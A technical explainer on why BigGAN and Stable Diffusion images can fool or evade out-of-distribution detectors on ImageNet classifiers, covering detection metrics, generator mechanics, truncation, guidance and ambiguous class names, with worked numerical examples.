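# Images from BigGAN and Stable Diffusion as out-of-distribution inputs for image classifiers

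## Image classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and generated images

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns the classes from labelled photographs and works best on pictures that resemble them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from some other source, so that a system can reject them or pass them to a person. Generative models are one such source. Their images are an awkward case because they can show classes the classifier has learned. A generated picture of a goldfish may be easier to classify than a photograph of a real one.

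Much of the evidence concerns BigGAN, which was trained on the same photographs as the classifier and generates images from class labels, and Stable Diffusion, which was trained on web images and generates images from text prompts. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) ran images from both through the same classifiers as part of a benchmark called BROAD. With one widely used classifier, most of the out-of-distribution detectors they tested rated BigGAN's images as more normal than real photographs, while nearly all of them rated Stable Diffusion's images as less normal, as expected.

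### From pixels to class probabilities

The photographs come from the part of ImageNet used for a yearly recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, collected from Flickr and other search engines. Each has one of 1,000 labels, some of them very specific, including 120 breeds of dog. Paid workers checked whether each candidate picture contained the object, and the organisers encouraged them to accept it regardless of clutter, partly hidden objects or the number of objects in the scene, so many ImageNet photographs are untidy. Pictures from this source count as in-distribution, and a detector compares generated images with them.

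Suppose one of these photographs, of a goldfish, goes into the classifier ResNet-50. The standard preparation in PyTorch's *resnet50*, a public implementation, resizes the picture to 256 pixels, crops it to the central 224 × 224 square, and rescales the colour values to a common range. That leaves 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A generated image of any size goes through the same steps, so it may lose some of its finest detail before it reaches the network's first layer.

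The layers then turn the pixels into 2,048 small grids of 7 by 7 values, and the network averages each grid to a single number. These 2,048 numbers are the features, a compact description of the picture which we can write as a vector $h$. The last layer computes one weighted sum of the features for every class $k$:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The weights $w_k$ and the offset $b_k$ come from training. The results $z_k$ are the logits, the raw class scores. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

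$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For three classes with logits of 5, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax therefore discards the logits' overall level, which is why some detectors use the logits directly.

A classifier's probabilities always add up to one across the known classes, with no entry for "none of these", so the top probability is a poor measure of confidence when taken at face value. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. But they also found that the top probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on correctly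 classified familiar ones, so it can still be useful for ranking images by familiarity.

Two classifiers recur in the experiments, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer (ViT). ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network that slides small filters across the image. It uses shortcuts to add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, a design that *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced to make very deep networks easier to train. ViT, proposed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the image into square patches and processes them the way a language model processes a sequence of words.

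A ViT with patches 16 pixels wide splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches. An extra learned vector passes through the layers alongside them, and its final state serves as the features. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a ViT trained on ImageNet alone was a few percentage points less accurate than a ResNet of similar size, but did very well when first trained on 14 million to 300 million images. The features of a ViT pretrained this way reflect far more images than the in-distribution set, which matters for OOD detection. In BROAD, the ViT classified 85.3% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 74.2% for the ResNet-50.

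### A score and a threshold

An OOD detector computes a score $s(x)$ for an image $x$ and flags the image as OOD if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. One of the simplest scores is one minus the top softmax probability. A detector that uses this score is post-hoc, meaning that it works on an already trained classifier without changing its training.

Papers differ on whether a higher score means a more familiar or a more unfamiliar image. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives familiar images higher scores. Here, a higher score always means a more unfamiliar image.

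It is not fully settled which inputs should count as "unfamiliar", but researchers usually separate two kinds of change. In semantic shift, the image shows a class that was not in the classifier's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of users uploading selfies to a food classifier. In covariate shift, the class is known but the look of the image has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

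Covariate shift changes the distribution of images, $P(x)$, but not $P(y \mid x)$, the correct label for a given image. Semantic shift is harder to define. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define it as a change in $P(y \mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays fixed. Taken literally, this can hardly happen with a new class, because pictures of a new object are new inputs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that a shift in the labels naturally brings a shift in the images. *ImageNet-OOD* uses a definition that is easier to apply, which is that the training and test sets share no classes.

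Whether an input belongs to a new class depends on how one reads the class list. For a classifier trained only on the classes "dog" and "vehicle", a cat is a new class. But the classifier may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is an unusual-looking example of a class it already knows.

A generated image of a known class involves covariate shift at most. For BROAD, Guille-Escuret and colleagues requested 25 images of every ImageNet class from each generator. If an image shows the requested class, one of the 1,000 labels is correct, and only the textures, colours or composition can differ from those of photographs. A perfect imitation of ImageNet would show neither covariate nor semantic shift. A generator can also produce something other than the requested class, which may introduce a semantic shift. Researchers disagree on whether a detector should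 flag a generated image that the classifier labels correctly.

### Comparing random pairs

To test a detector, researchers compute its score on a set of in-distribution images and on a set of OOD images and then measure how well the scores separate the two. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how the rate of correct detections trades off against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. Its area has a simpler meaning, which Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv use as their definition of detection performance in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (2023). It is the chance that a random pair, one image from each set, comes out in the right order:

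$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{OOD}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

Ties count as half. A value of 100% means that every OOD image scores above every in-distribution one, and guessing gives 50%.

In an invented example, five photographs and five generated images make 25 pairs with one of each. An image's score is one minus the classifier's top softmax probability, so a score of 0.05 means the classifier gave its first choice a probability of 95%.

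| Images | OOD scores | Pairs in which the generated image scores higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 | – | – |
| Generator A | 0.15, 0.35, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 | 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 20/25 = 80% |
| Generator B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.25 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 6/25 = 24% |

A detector works as intended on images from Generator A. But the classifier labels images from Generator B with more certainty than it labels most photographs, so the generated image gets the higher score in only 6 of 25 pairs.

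A result of 24% means that the detector's scores differ between the two sets of images, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. A score unrelated to the origin of the images would give a result near 50%. Reversing the sign of the score would turn 24% into 76%. On BigGAN images with a ResNet-50, Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured 32.46% for a detector called ViM, which would become 67.54% on reversal.

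The reversal is of little practical help, though, because it would also lower the AUROC for generator A from 80% to 20%, and whoever runs the detector seldom knows in advance which generator an image came from. An AUROC of exactly 50% also does not prove that two sets have the same scores. If half of the generated images scored below every photograph and the other half scored above every photograph, the AUROC would be 50%, although anyone looking at the scores could tell the sets apart.

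The differing sign conventions do not distort published AUROC values. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping which set counts as positive and also reversing the score does not change the AUROC. Doing only one of these changes the AUROC to 1 minus its original value.

### Errors at a fixed threshold

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system needs just one. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, where the "positives" are the in-distribution images. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images are accepted as in-distribution, then measure the share of OOD images that are also accepted. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%.

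Five photographs are too few for an exact 95%, so a threshold of 0.60, which all five pass, serves as a rough substitute. Three of generator A's five images also pass, a false positive rate of 60% despite the respectable AUROC. All five of generator B's images pass. Guille-Escuret and colleagues left FPR95 out of BROAD because they found it redundant with the AUROC. It may be redundant for ranking detectors, but an operator cannot tell from the AUROC alone how many generated images would pass.

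Neither measure depends on how common generated images are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming pictures are generated and the detector has an FPR95 of 60%. It flags 40 of the generated images and 495 of the 9,900 photographs, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

### Two ways to generate an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives both real and generated images and outputs the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the following quantity and $G$ to lower it:

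$$E_x[\log D(x)] + E_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images, and the second is an average over generated ones. In a class-conditional GAN such as BigGAN, both networks also receive a class label. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and the generator produces an image in a single pass.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ to make $x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$, where $a_t$ shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero as the step number $t$ grows. The network learns to estimate $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little of the estimated noise at each step. A text-to-image diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion also gives the network a text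 prompt at every step, which steers the image towards the description.

### Scoring the generators

People who build generators need to measure quality, and the two common measures both rely on an image classifier, usually a network called Inception that learned from ImageNet. The Inception Score (IS) uses its class probabilities:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(E_x\, \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

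Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's prediction for one generated image and $p(y)$ is the average prediction over all of them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first distribution differs from the second: $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$. The score is high when each prediction is concentrated on one class and the predictions together cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1, when every image gets the same prediction, to 1,000, when every prediction is certain and all classes are predicted equally often.

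The formula doesn't use real photographs. A generator that kept producing the same easily recognised picture for each class would get the top score.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) does compare generated images with real ones, using features in place of class probabilities. It takes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in each set, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated:

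$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when the means and covariances agree, and lower values mean that the sets are more alike. For a single feature the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If both sets have the same mean but the real images have a standard deviation of 2 and the generated ones of 1, the FID is 1. Each of those generated images might lie close to the centre of the real ones and look typical to a detector that examines one image at a time, but the FID would still be above zero because the set as a whole varies too little.

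## How BigGAN makes an image and why classifiers recognise it easily

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, built BigGAN from an existing class-conditional GAN by widening its networks and training it on 2,048 images at a time instead of 256. These and other changes raised the Inception Score of 128-pixel images from 52.5, the previous best, to 166.5. They also trained versions for 256- and 512-pixel images, and a deeper variant, BigGAN-deep, that scores better at every size.

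### From noise to pixels

To make a 256×256 image of a goldfish, the generator needs two inputs. One is the noise vector $z$, 140 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other is the class embedding, 128 numbers learned during training that represent the class "goldfish".

The program cuts the noise into seven chunks of 20 numbers and attaches the class embedding to each, which makes seven vectors of 148 numbers. A linear layer turns the first vector into a 4 by 4 grid with 1,536 values (channels) at each position. Six successive blocks then each double the grid's width and height, bringing it to 256 by 256 and reducing the channels to 96. Each block enlarges the grid by copying values into neighbouring positions and processes the result with small filters. This enlargement can leave regular traces in the pixels, which some detectors look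 for. Before the last block, an attention layer combines information from distant parts of the picture. A final filter converts the 96 channels into red, green and blue.

The other six vectors control the six blocks through class-conditional batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation shifts and rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. The conditional version then multiplies the result by a gain $\gamma$ and adds a bias $\beta$, both of which depend on the class:

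$$a' = \gamma(c, z_i)\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta(c, z_i)$$

Here $a$ is a value in the channel, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, $c$ is the class embedding and $z_i$ is the block's chunk of noise. For instance, if a channel produced orange scales, a large gain would strengthen it for goldfish and a small one would suppress it for spaniels. The filters are the same for all 1,000 classes, but the class affects the picture at every scale, from the coarse layout in the first block to the fine texture in the last.

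### One learned vector per class

The discriminator reduces an image to a feature vector $g(x)$ and combines that with a vector $v_y$ that it has learned for the image's class $y$. *A Unified View of cGANs with and without Classifiers* (2021) writes the output as

$$D(x, y) = (w + v_y) \cdot g(x) + b$$

The vector $w$ is the same for all classes and measures general realism, while $v_y$ measures how well the features fit the class. *cGANs with Projection Discriminator* (Miyato and Koyama, 2018) introduced this design. BigGAN uses it with the hinge version of the GAN objective, which trains the generator to raise $D(G(z,y), y)$. The generator can do this by making images whose features have a large component along $v_y$. Brock and colleagues describe the effect as encouraging samples "whose features match a learned class prototype".

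This helps to explain why classifiers recognise the images easily. A classifier's logit, $w_k \cdot h + b_k$, also includes the product of image features and a class vector. The discriminator and a ResNet-50 have different features, but both learn from the same photographs and labels, so an image that fits the discriminator's vector for a class well will probably fit the classifier's too.

The derivation by Miyato and Koyama gives a reason not to take the word "prototype" too literally. They start from the best possible discriminator, whose output is a log ratio of probabilities under the real distribution $q$ and the generated distribution $p$:

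$$\log\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} + \log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

If a softmax over the same features describes the labels in both distributions, the first term contains the class vector $v_y = v_y^q - v_y^p$, the difference between the class weights for real images and those for generated ones. For goldfish, this vector represents the features that generated images still lack compared with real ones. If the generator matched the real class exactly, the difference would be zero and would no longer push the generator towards those features. The design explains why training favours recognisable images, but it does not prove that the finished generator overshoots. Miyato and Koyama call the effect on the generator's training "a little unclear".

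An older design put stronger pressure on the generator to make recognisable images by adding a classifier to the discriminator and rewarding the generator directly when that classifier identified the requested class. Miyato and Koyama warned that this may favour images that are particularly easy to classify. When they trained such a model on 1,000 classes, it eventually produced only one image for most classes. Even at its best point before this collapse, its FID within classes was much worse than the projection design's (260.0 against 103.1), although their Inception Scores were almost equal (28.5 and 29.7). According to the survey *GANs Conditioning Methods* (2024), the later StyleGAN family also adopted projection discriminators.

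### Truncation

A trained generator can take noise from a different distribution than the one used in training. Brock and colleagues got better-looking images by redrawing any value in the noise vector $z$ whose magnitude exceeded a threshold, which they called the truncation trick. A threshold of 2 replaces about 5% of the values, while a threshold of 0.5 replaces 62% and reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to about 0.28. Lowering the threshold moves the samples towards the generator's most typical picture of each class and makes them cleaner and more alike.

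At 256 pixels, BigGAN-deep had an IS of 171.4 and an FID of 6.9 without truncation. At the truncation setting with the highest IS, the scores were 317 and 27. The FID got worse because truncation reduces variety within each class, which raises the FID but doesn't lower the IS.

Some generators produce oversaturated images when the noise is truncated. Brock and colleagues added a small penalty during training that keeps the filters in each layer dissimilar, which raised the share of their models that worked with truncation from 16% to 60%. How easily a classifier recognises BigGAN images depends partly on whether the experimenter truncates the noise, so two test sets from the same network can differ greatly.

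### The Inception Score as a measure of confidence

The IS has a close connection to OOD detection. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, rewrite its logarithm as a difference between two entropies:

$$\ln \text{IS} = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. $H(y)$ is the entropy of the average prediction over all images, and $H(y \mid x)$ is the average entropy of the predictions for single images. If the predictions as a whole cover the 1,000 classes evenly, $H(y)$ equals $\ln 1000$, or 6.91 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and so

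$$H(y \mid x) = \ln 1000 - \ln \text{IS}$$

An IS of 233 then means an average entropy of 1.46 nats. That is the uncertainty of an even choice between about four classes.

The entropy of a classifier's prediction can serve as an OOD score, since a spread-out prediction suggests an unfamiliar image. If the generated images cover the classes evenly, raising the IS is equivalent to lowering the average of this score. Choosing a generator or truncation setting for its high IS therefore favours images that a confidence-based detector will tend to accept.

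The table below applies the formula to scores that Brock and colleagues report for 256-pixel images, assuming that the images cover the classes evenly.

| Images | Inception Score | Average entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, no truncation | 171.4 | 1.76 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation set to match validation photographs | 232.5 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet validation photographs | 234 | 1.45 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation set for the highest IS | 317 | 1.15 |
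| ImageNet training photographs | 377 | 0.98 |

Barratt and Sharma measured the entropy on validation photographs directly and got 1.97 bits, or 1.37 nats, which is close to the 1.45 in the table.

BigGAN-deep's score of 232.5 is close to the 234 of real photographs because Brock and colleagues chose the truncation setting at which the two scores agree. They did the same at 512 pixels, where BigGAN-deep scored 241.5 and validation photographs scored 241. Their introduction also gives a score of 233 "for real data", but this is the score of training photographs at 128 pixels, whereas validation photographs at that size score only 166.

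A better comparison is between the score of 317 that BigGAN-deep can reach and the score of 234 for photographs that the Inception network had not seen. The network's predictions are on average more confident for images generated with strong truncation than for new photographs. They are more confident still for its training photographs, as Brock and colleagues point out, because it was trained on their labels. Confidence therefore depends on closeness to the training set as well as on realism.

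An example by Barratt and Sharma shows how a sample can be easier to classify than any real one. Suppose the data are numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, and each curve is a class. Real values near 0 are ambiguous. A value of 100 is almost certainly from the right-hand class, although real data would practically never contain it. The generator with the best possible score would produce only infinitely large positive and negative numbers. A classifier's confidence shows which side of a boundary an input lies on, and can be highest far from all the data.

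The IS is still an imperfect proxy for a detector's results. It averages over images, while the AUROC depends on how individual generated and real images rank against each other. It is computed with an Inception network, and Barratt and Sharma found that retrained versions of the network with nearly the same accuracy gave noticeably different scores. It also doesn't account for the requested class, as *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) notes, so a confident prediction of the wrong class counts as much as a correct one.

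### Distance to the training photographs

BigGAN's discriminator memorised much of its training data. Brock and colleagues found that it classified more than 98% of training examples correctly as real or generated, but only 50–55% of validation photographs, which is no better than guessing. Since the generator learns only through the discriminator, it might imitate particular photographs. But when Brock and colleagues compared some generated images with their nearest training images, they found them visually distinct.

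Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) used a stricter comparison in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*. They tested whether generated images lie closer to the training set than new photographs do, because even new photographs and images from a generator that doesn't copy will sometimes be close to a training photograph. They ran the test on three classes, "coffee", "soap bubble" and "schooner", each with about 1,300 training photographs, 2,000 generated images and 50 test photographs.

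An Inception network first converted every image into 2,048 features, which they reduced to the 64 directions along which the training photographs vary most. For each generated image and each test photograph, they then measured the distance to the nearest training photograph. With $m$ generated images and $n$ test photographs there are $mn$ pairs, and $U$ is the number of pairs in which the generated image is farther away. If the two kinds of image were equally close, $U$ would be about $mn/2$. The test expresses the deviation from that value in standard deviations:

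$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

A negative $Z_U$ means that the generated images are too close to the training photographs. A generator can copy some kinds of picture and produce others badly, so Meehan and colleagues divided each class into three groups of similar images and computed $Z_U$ for each group. They then averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of the test photographs.

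The ratio $U/mn$ is the AUROC a detector would get if it used the distance to the nearest training photograph as its OOD score. A negative $Z_U$ corresponds to an AUROC below 50%.

The average stayed well below zero until the truncation threshold was almost at its maximum, so at most settings BigGAN's images lay closer to the training photographs than real test photographs did. However, the evidence is limited to three of the 1,000 classes, with only 50 test photographs in each, and the effects in single groups were modest. At a threshold of 2, one group of coffee images had a $Z_U$ of −1.46. If the three groups were equally large, the generated image was farther from the training set than the test photograph in about 40% of pairs. Another group of coffee images had a $Z_U$ of +1.40, so its samples were farther from the training set than real photographs were.

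Meehan and colleagues call the result data-copying, but truncation could produce it without any copying. Images near the centre of a class have many neighbours, so a generator that avoids unusual pictures will produce images close to training photographs. The distinction matters for privacy or copyright but makes little difference to a detector, because in both cases the images it receives are unusually close to the classifier's training images.

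### Recognisable images that lack variety

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, proposed two measures that separate recognisability from variety. GAN-test trains a classifier on real photographs and measures its accuracy on generated images. GAN-train does the reverse, training only on generated images and testing on real photographs. A generator that made one perfect picture of each class would do very well on GAN-test and badly on GAN-train.

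They checked this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by damaging the real training set in controlled ways. Shrinking a slightly noisy copy of the set to 5,000 images left GAN-test at 95% but lowered GAN-train from 91% to 80%. Randomly replacing up to 20% of the pixels with black or white hardly changed GAN-train but cut GAN-test from 82% to 15%.

On ImageNet, the best generator that Shmelkov and colleagues tested was SNGAN, a predecessor of BigGAN that also uses a projection discriminator. It scored 39.5% on GAN-test and 9.3% on GAN-train, while a classifier trained on real photographs labelled 59.1% of other real photographs correctly. SNGAN's images were harder to recognise than real ones, so a projection discriminator is not enough to make images easy for a classifier. BigGAN's images are easier to recognise than real photographs, and the ResNet-50 used by Guille-Escuret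 and colleagues classified 88.6% of them correctly. Shmelkov and colleagues would take a GAN-test score far above the accuracy on real photographs as a sign of memorisation. Truncation is another possible cause, because it removes the unusual images that a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, ran the GAN-train experiment with BigGAN-deep. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on these images, and tested it on real validation photographs. At 256 pixels, it labelled 42.65% of the photographs correctly, compared with 73.09% for a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs. This was BigGAN-deep's best result across several truncation settings.

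| Training images | Truncation parameter | IS | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 0.2 | 339.06 | 20.75 | 5.11% |
| BigGAN-deep | 0.5 | 316.31 | 14.37 | 15.66% |
| BigGAN-deep | 1.0 | 214.64 | 7.42 | 39.07% |
| BigGAN-deep | 1.5 | 109.39 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| BigGAN-deep | 2.0 | 49.54 | 28.67 | 40.98% |
| Real photographs | – | 331.83 | 2.47 | 73.09% |

The parameter is on a different scale from Brock and colleagues' threshold. Ravuri and Vinyals describe it as redrawing noise values beyond twice the listed number. Redrawing alone would make settings of 1.5 and 2.0 almost identical, because very few normally distributed values lie beyond 3, so the highest settings probably stretched the noise as well. The scores for real images also differ from those of Brock and colleagues, so comparisons are only safe within the table.

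The images in the first row are easy to recognise but lack variety. An Inception network classifies them with slightly more confidence than it does real photographs, yet a classifier trained on them misclassifies 95% of real photographs. Across the truncation settings, the correlation between IS and accuracy was −0.86.

In the same study, VQ-VAE-2, which learns by estimating probabilities instead of using a discriminator in this way, led to an accuracy of 54.83%. Its images scored much worse on the usual measures, with an IS of 43.44 and an FID of 38.05, but they covered the classes better. Adding truncated BigGAN-deep images to the real training set raised top-five accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses, by about 0.2 percentage points from 92.97%, while adding the other generated images lowered it.

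### Predicting accuracy on real photographs

Classifiers are not always more accurate on GAN images than on real photographs. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained a BigGAN and a range of classifiers on the same photographs. They trained the BigGAN with DiffAug, which applies the same random alterations to real and generated images. They then measured each classifier's accuracy on the BigGAN's images and used it, unadjusted, to predict the classifier's accuracy on real test photographs.

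The predictions accounted for about 80% of the variation in test accuracy between classifiers on CIFAR-10 ($R^2 = 0.804$) and 92% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet ($R^2 = 0.918$). On these datasets, generated images were about as hard to classify as unseen photographs. Zhang and colleagues drew the noise from the generator's default distribution, and truncating it would probably have made the samples easier to classify and the predictions too optimistic. They did not test the full ImageNet, so their result does not conflict with the 88.6%.

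A second finding is harder to reconcile with the data-copying test. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used the classifiers' own features to compute a version of the FID for each class, then added up the results. For every classifier with a training accuracy of at least 97%, the generated images were closer to the test photographs than to the training photographs. However, Meehan and colleagues compared individual images with their nearest neighbours, while Zhang and colleagues compared the means and spreads of whole sets. A classifier that has almost perfectly learned its training photographs may also give them unusually distinct features, which would put both the test photographs and the generated images far from them. The generators and datasets also differ, so neither result establishes how the standard BigGAN behaves across ImageNet.

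### Classes that BigGAN draws badly

BigGAN generates some classes better than others. Brock and colleagues found that it generates dogs much more easily than crowds. Dogs make up a large part of ImageNet, and texture is mostly enough to tell the breeds apart. Crowds are rare in the data and depend on large-scale structure, such as where bodies and faces go, and people quickly notice errors in them. The difficulty grows at high resolution. Meehan and colleagues saw highly distorted people in one group of soap-bubble images that lay far from the training photographs.

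In partly trained models, Brock and colleagues also observed "class leakage", where an image of one class has properties of another. A classifier could mislabel such an image or be less confident about it, so a detector may well flag some BigGAN images even when the average detector score for the whole set is low.

Ravuri and Vinyals found further weak classes by breaking down their accuracy results by class. The classifier trained only on BigGAN-deep images recognised none of the real validation photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. For six classes, including red fox, squirrel monkey and strawberry, it did slightly better than the classifier trained on real photographs.

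## How Stable Diffusion makes an image and where it departs from ImageNet

Stable Diffusion takes a text prompt, whereas BigGAN takes a class label, so an experimenter who wants a goldfish has to ask for one in words. Those words may also have a meaning other than the intended class, the right object may appear in an unusual form or setting, and the image may differ in style from ImageNet's photographs.

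### From a prompt to pixels

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoising network, and a pair of networks that compress and restore images (Bansal and Grover, 2023, *Leaving Reality to Imagination*). The sizes below are for the first versions (1.x), which generate images of 512 by 512 pixels.

Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt "a photo of a goldfish" through the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. The encoder turns the prompt into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. CLIP also has an image encoder, and the two encoders give an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. Researchers often use that similarity to check whether a generated image matches its prompt.

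The program then fills a compressed grid, called the latent $z$, with random noise. The grid has 64 by 64 positions with four values at each, or 16,384 numbers. The program uses this grid because filling a whole image with noise would take 786,432 numbers.

At each step $t$, the denoising network receives the current latent $z_t$ and the text vectors, which its attention layers connect to positions in the grid. It returns an estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ of the noise. In a common method, the program uses this estimate to guess the finished latent:

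$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

It then mixes the guess with a smaller amount of the same noise to get the latent for the next step, $s$:

$$z_s = \sqrt{a_s}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_s}\,\hat\varepsilon$$

The early denoising steps determine the layout, and the later steps add detail. After about 20 to 100 steps, the decoder converts the latent into an image with eight times its width and height. Some detectors use the traces that decoding leaves in the fine detail.

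BigGAN learns its class embedding for goldfish from about 1,300 ImageNet photographs. Nothing in Stable Diffusion's training indicates which images belong in ImageNet's goldfish class or what the photographs in that class usually look like.

The training data seem to matter more here than the diffusion process. Bansal and Grover compared Stable Diffusion with a similar diffusion model trained only on ImageNet and its labels. They added images from each model to the training photographs of 100 classes and tested the resulting classifiers on sketches. Images from the ImageNet-only model left accuracy at about 28%, while those from Stable Diffusion raised it to 48.4%. Some of the Stable Diffusion prompts were for sketches, but even images made from prompts of the form "a photo of a goldfish" raised accuracy to 35.7%.

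### Guidance

At every step, the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt, $\varepsilon_c$, and another with an empty prompt, $\varepsilon_\varnothing$. The program combines them with a guidance weight $w$:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

A weight of 1 gives the same estimate as using the prompt alone, and larger weights exaggerate the prompt's effect. If the estimate for one value is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, Stable Diffusion's default weight of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95.

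The formula has a connection to classification. For an ideal network, the noise estimate is proportional to $-\nabla \log p(z_t \mid c)$, so removing noise moves the latent towards more probable images. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two estimates is then

$$\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_\varnothing \;\propto\; -\nabla \log p(c \mid z_t)$$

Guidance pushes the latent towards images from which the prompt is easier to infer. Like truncation in BigGAN, it makes images more recognisable but less varied. But Stable Diffusion uses a prompt instead of a class label, so guidance helps an ImageNet classifier only if the prompt and the class mean the same thing.

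In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) measured the effect with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A classifier trained on ImageNet photographs labelled 80.8% of real validation photographs correctly. On generated images, its accuracy was 72.2% at a guidance weight of 7.5 and 59.2% at 2.5. The trend reversed when classifiers were trained on generated images and tested on real photographs, with an accuracy of 26.3% for training images generated at 7.5 and 43.4% for those generated at 2.5.

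They also measured how far, on average, the CLIP vectors of each class's images lie from their centre. In units of $10^{-5}$, this spread was 1.23 at a guidance weight of 7.5, 2.05 at 2.5, and 2.98 for ImageNet's photographs. Lower guidance made the images more varied and harder to classify, but even at 2.5 they varied less than real photographs.

### Names with another meaning

ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. In ImageNet a "drake" is a duck, but when Marwood and colleagues used the name as a prompt, they got pictures of the musician Drake. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) reports generated images with the wrong meaning for "wing" and "papillon", a dog breed whose name is French for butterfly. A "walking stick" in ImageNet is an insect, but some of the generated images showed canes. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) examined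 a public set of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and shows eight misaligned classes, among them drake, jay, ox, ski mask and turnstile.

Some ImageNet classes share a name, such as the two "crane" classes, one for the machine and one for the bird. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) reports results for a classifier that compares photographs with text descriptions. With simple descriptions, it recognised 0% of the machines and 46% of the birds. Descriptions based on the WordNet meanings raised these figures to 76% and 78%. The experiment used real photographs, but the prompt "crane" is just as ambiguous for an image generator.

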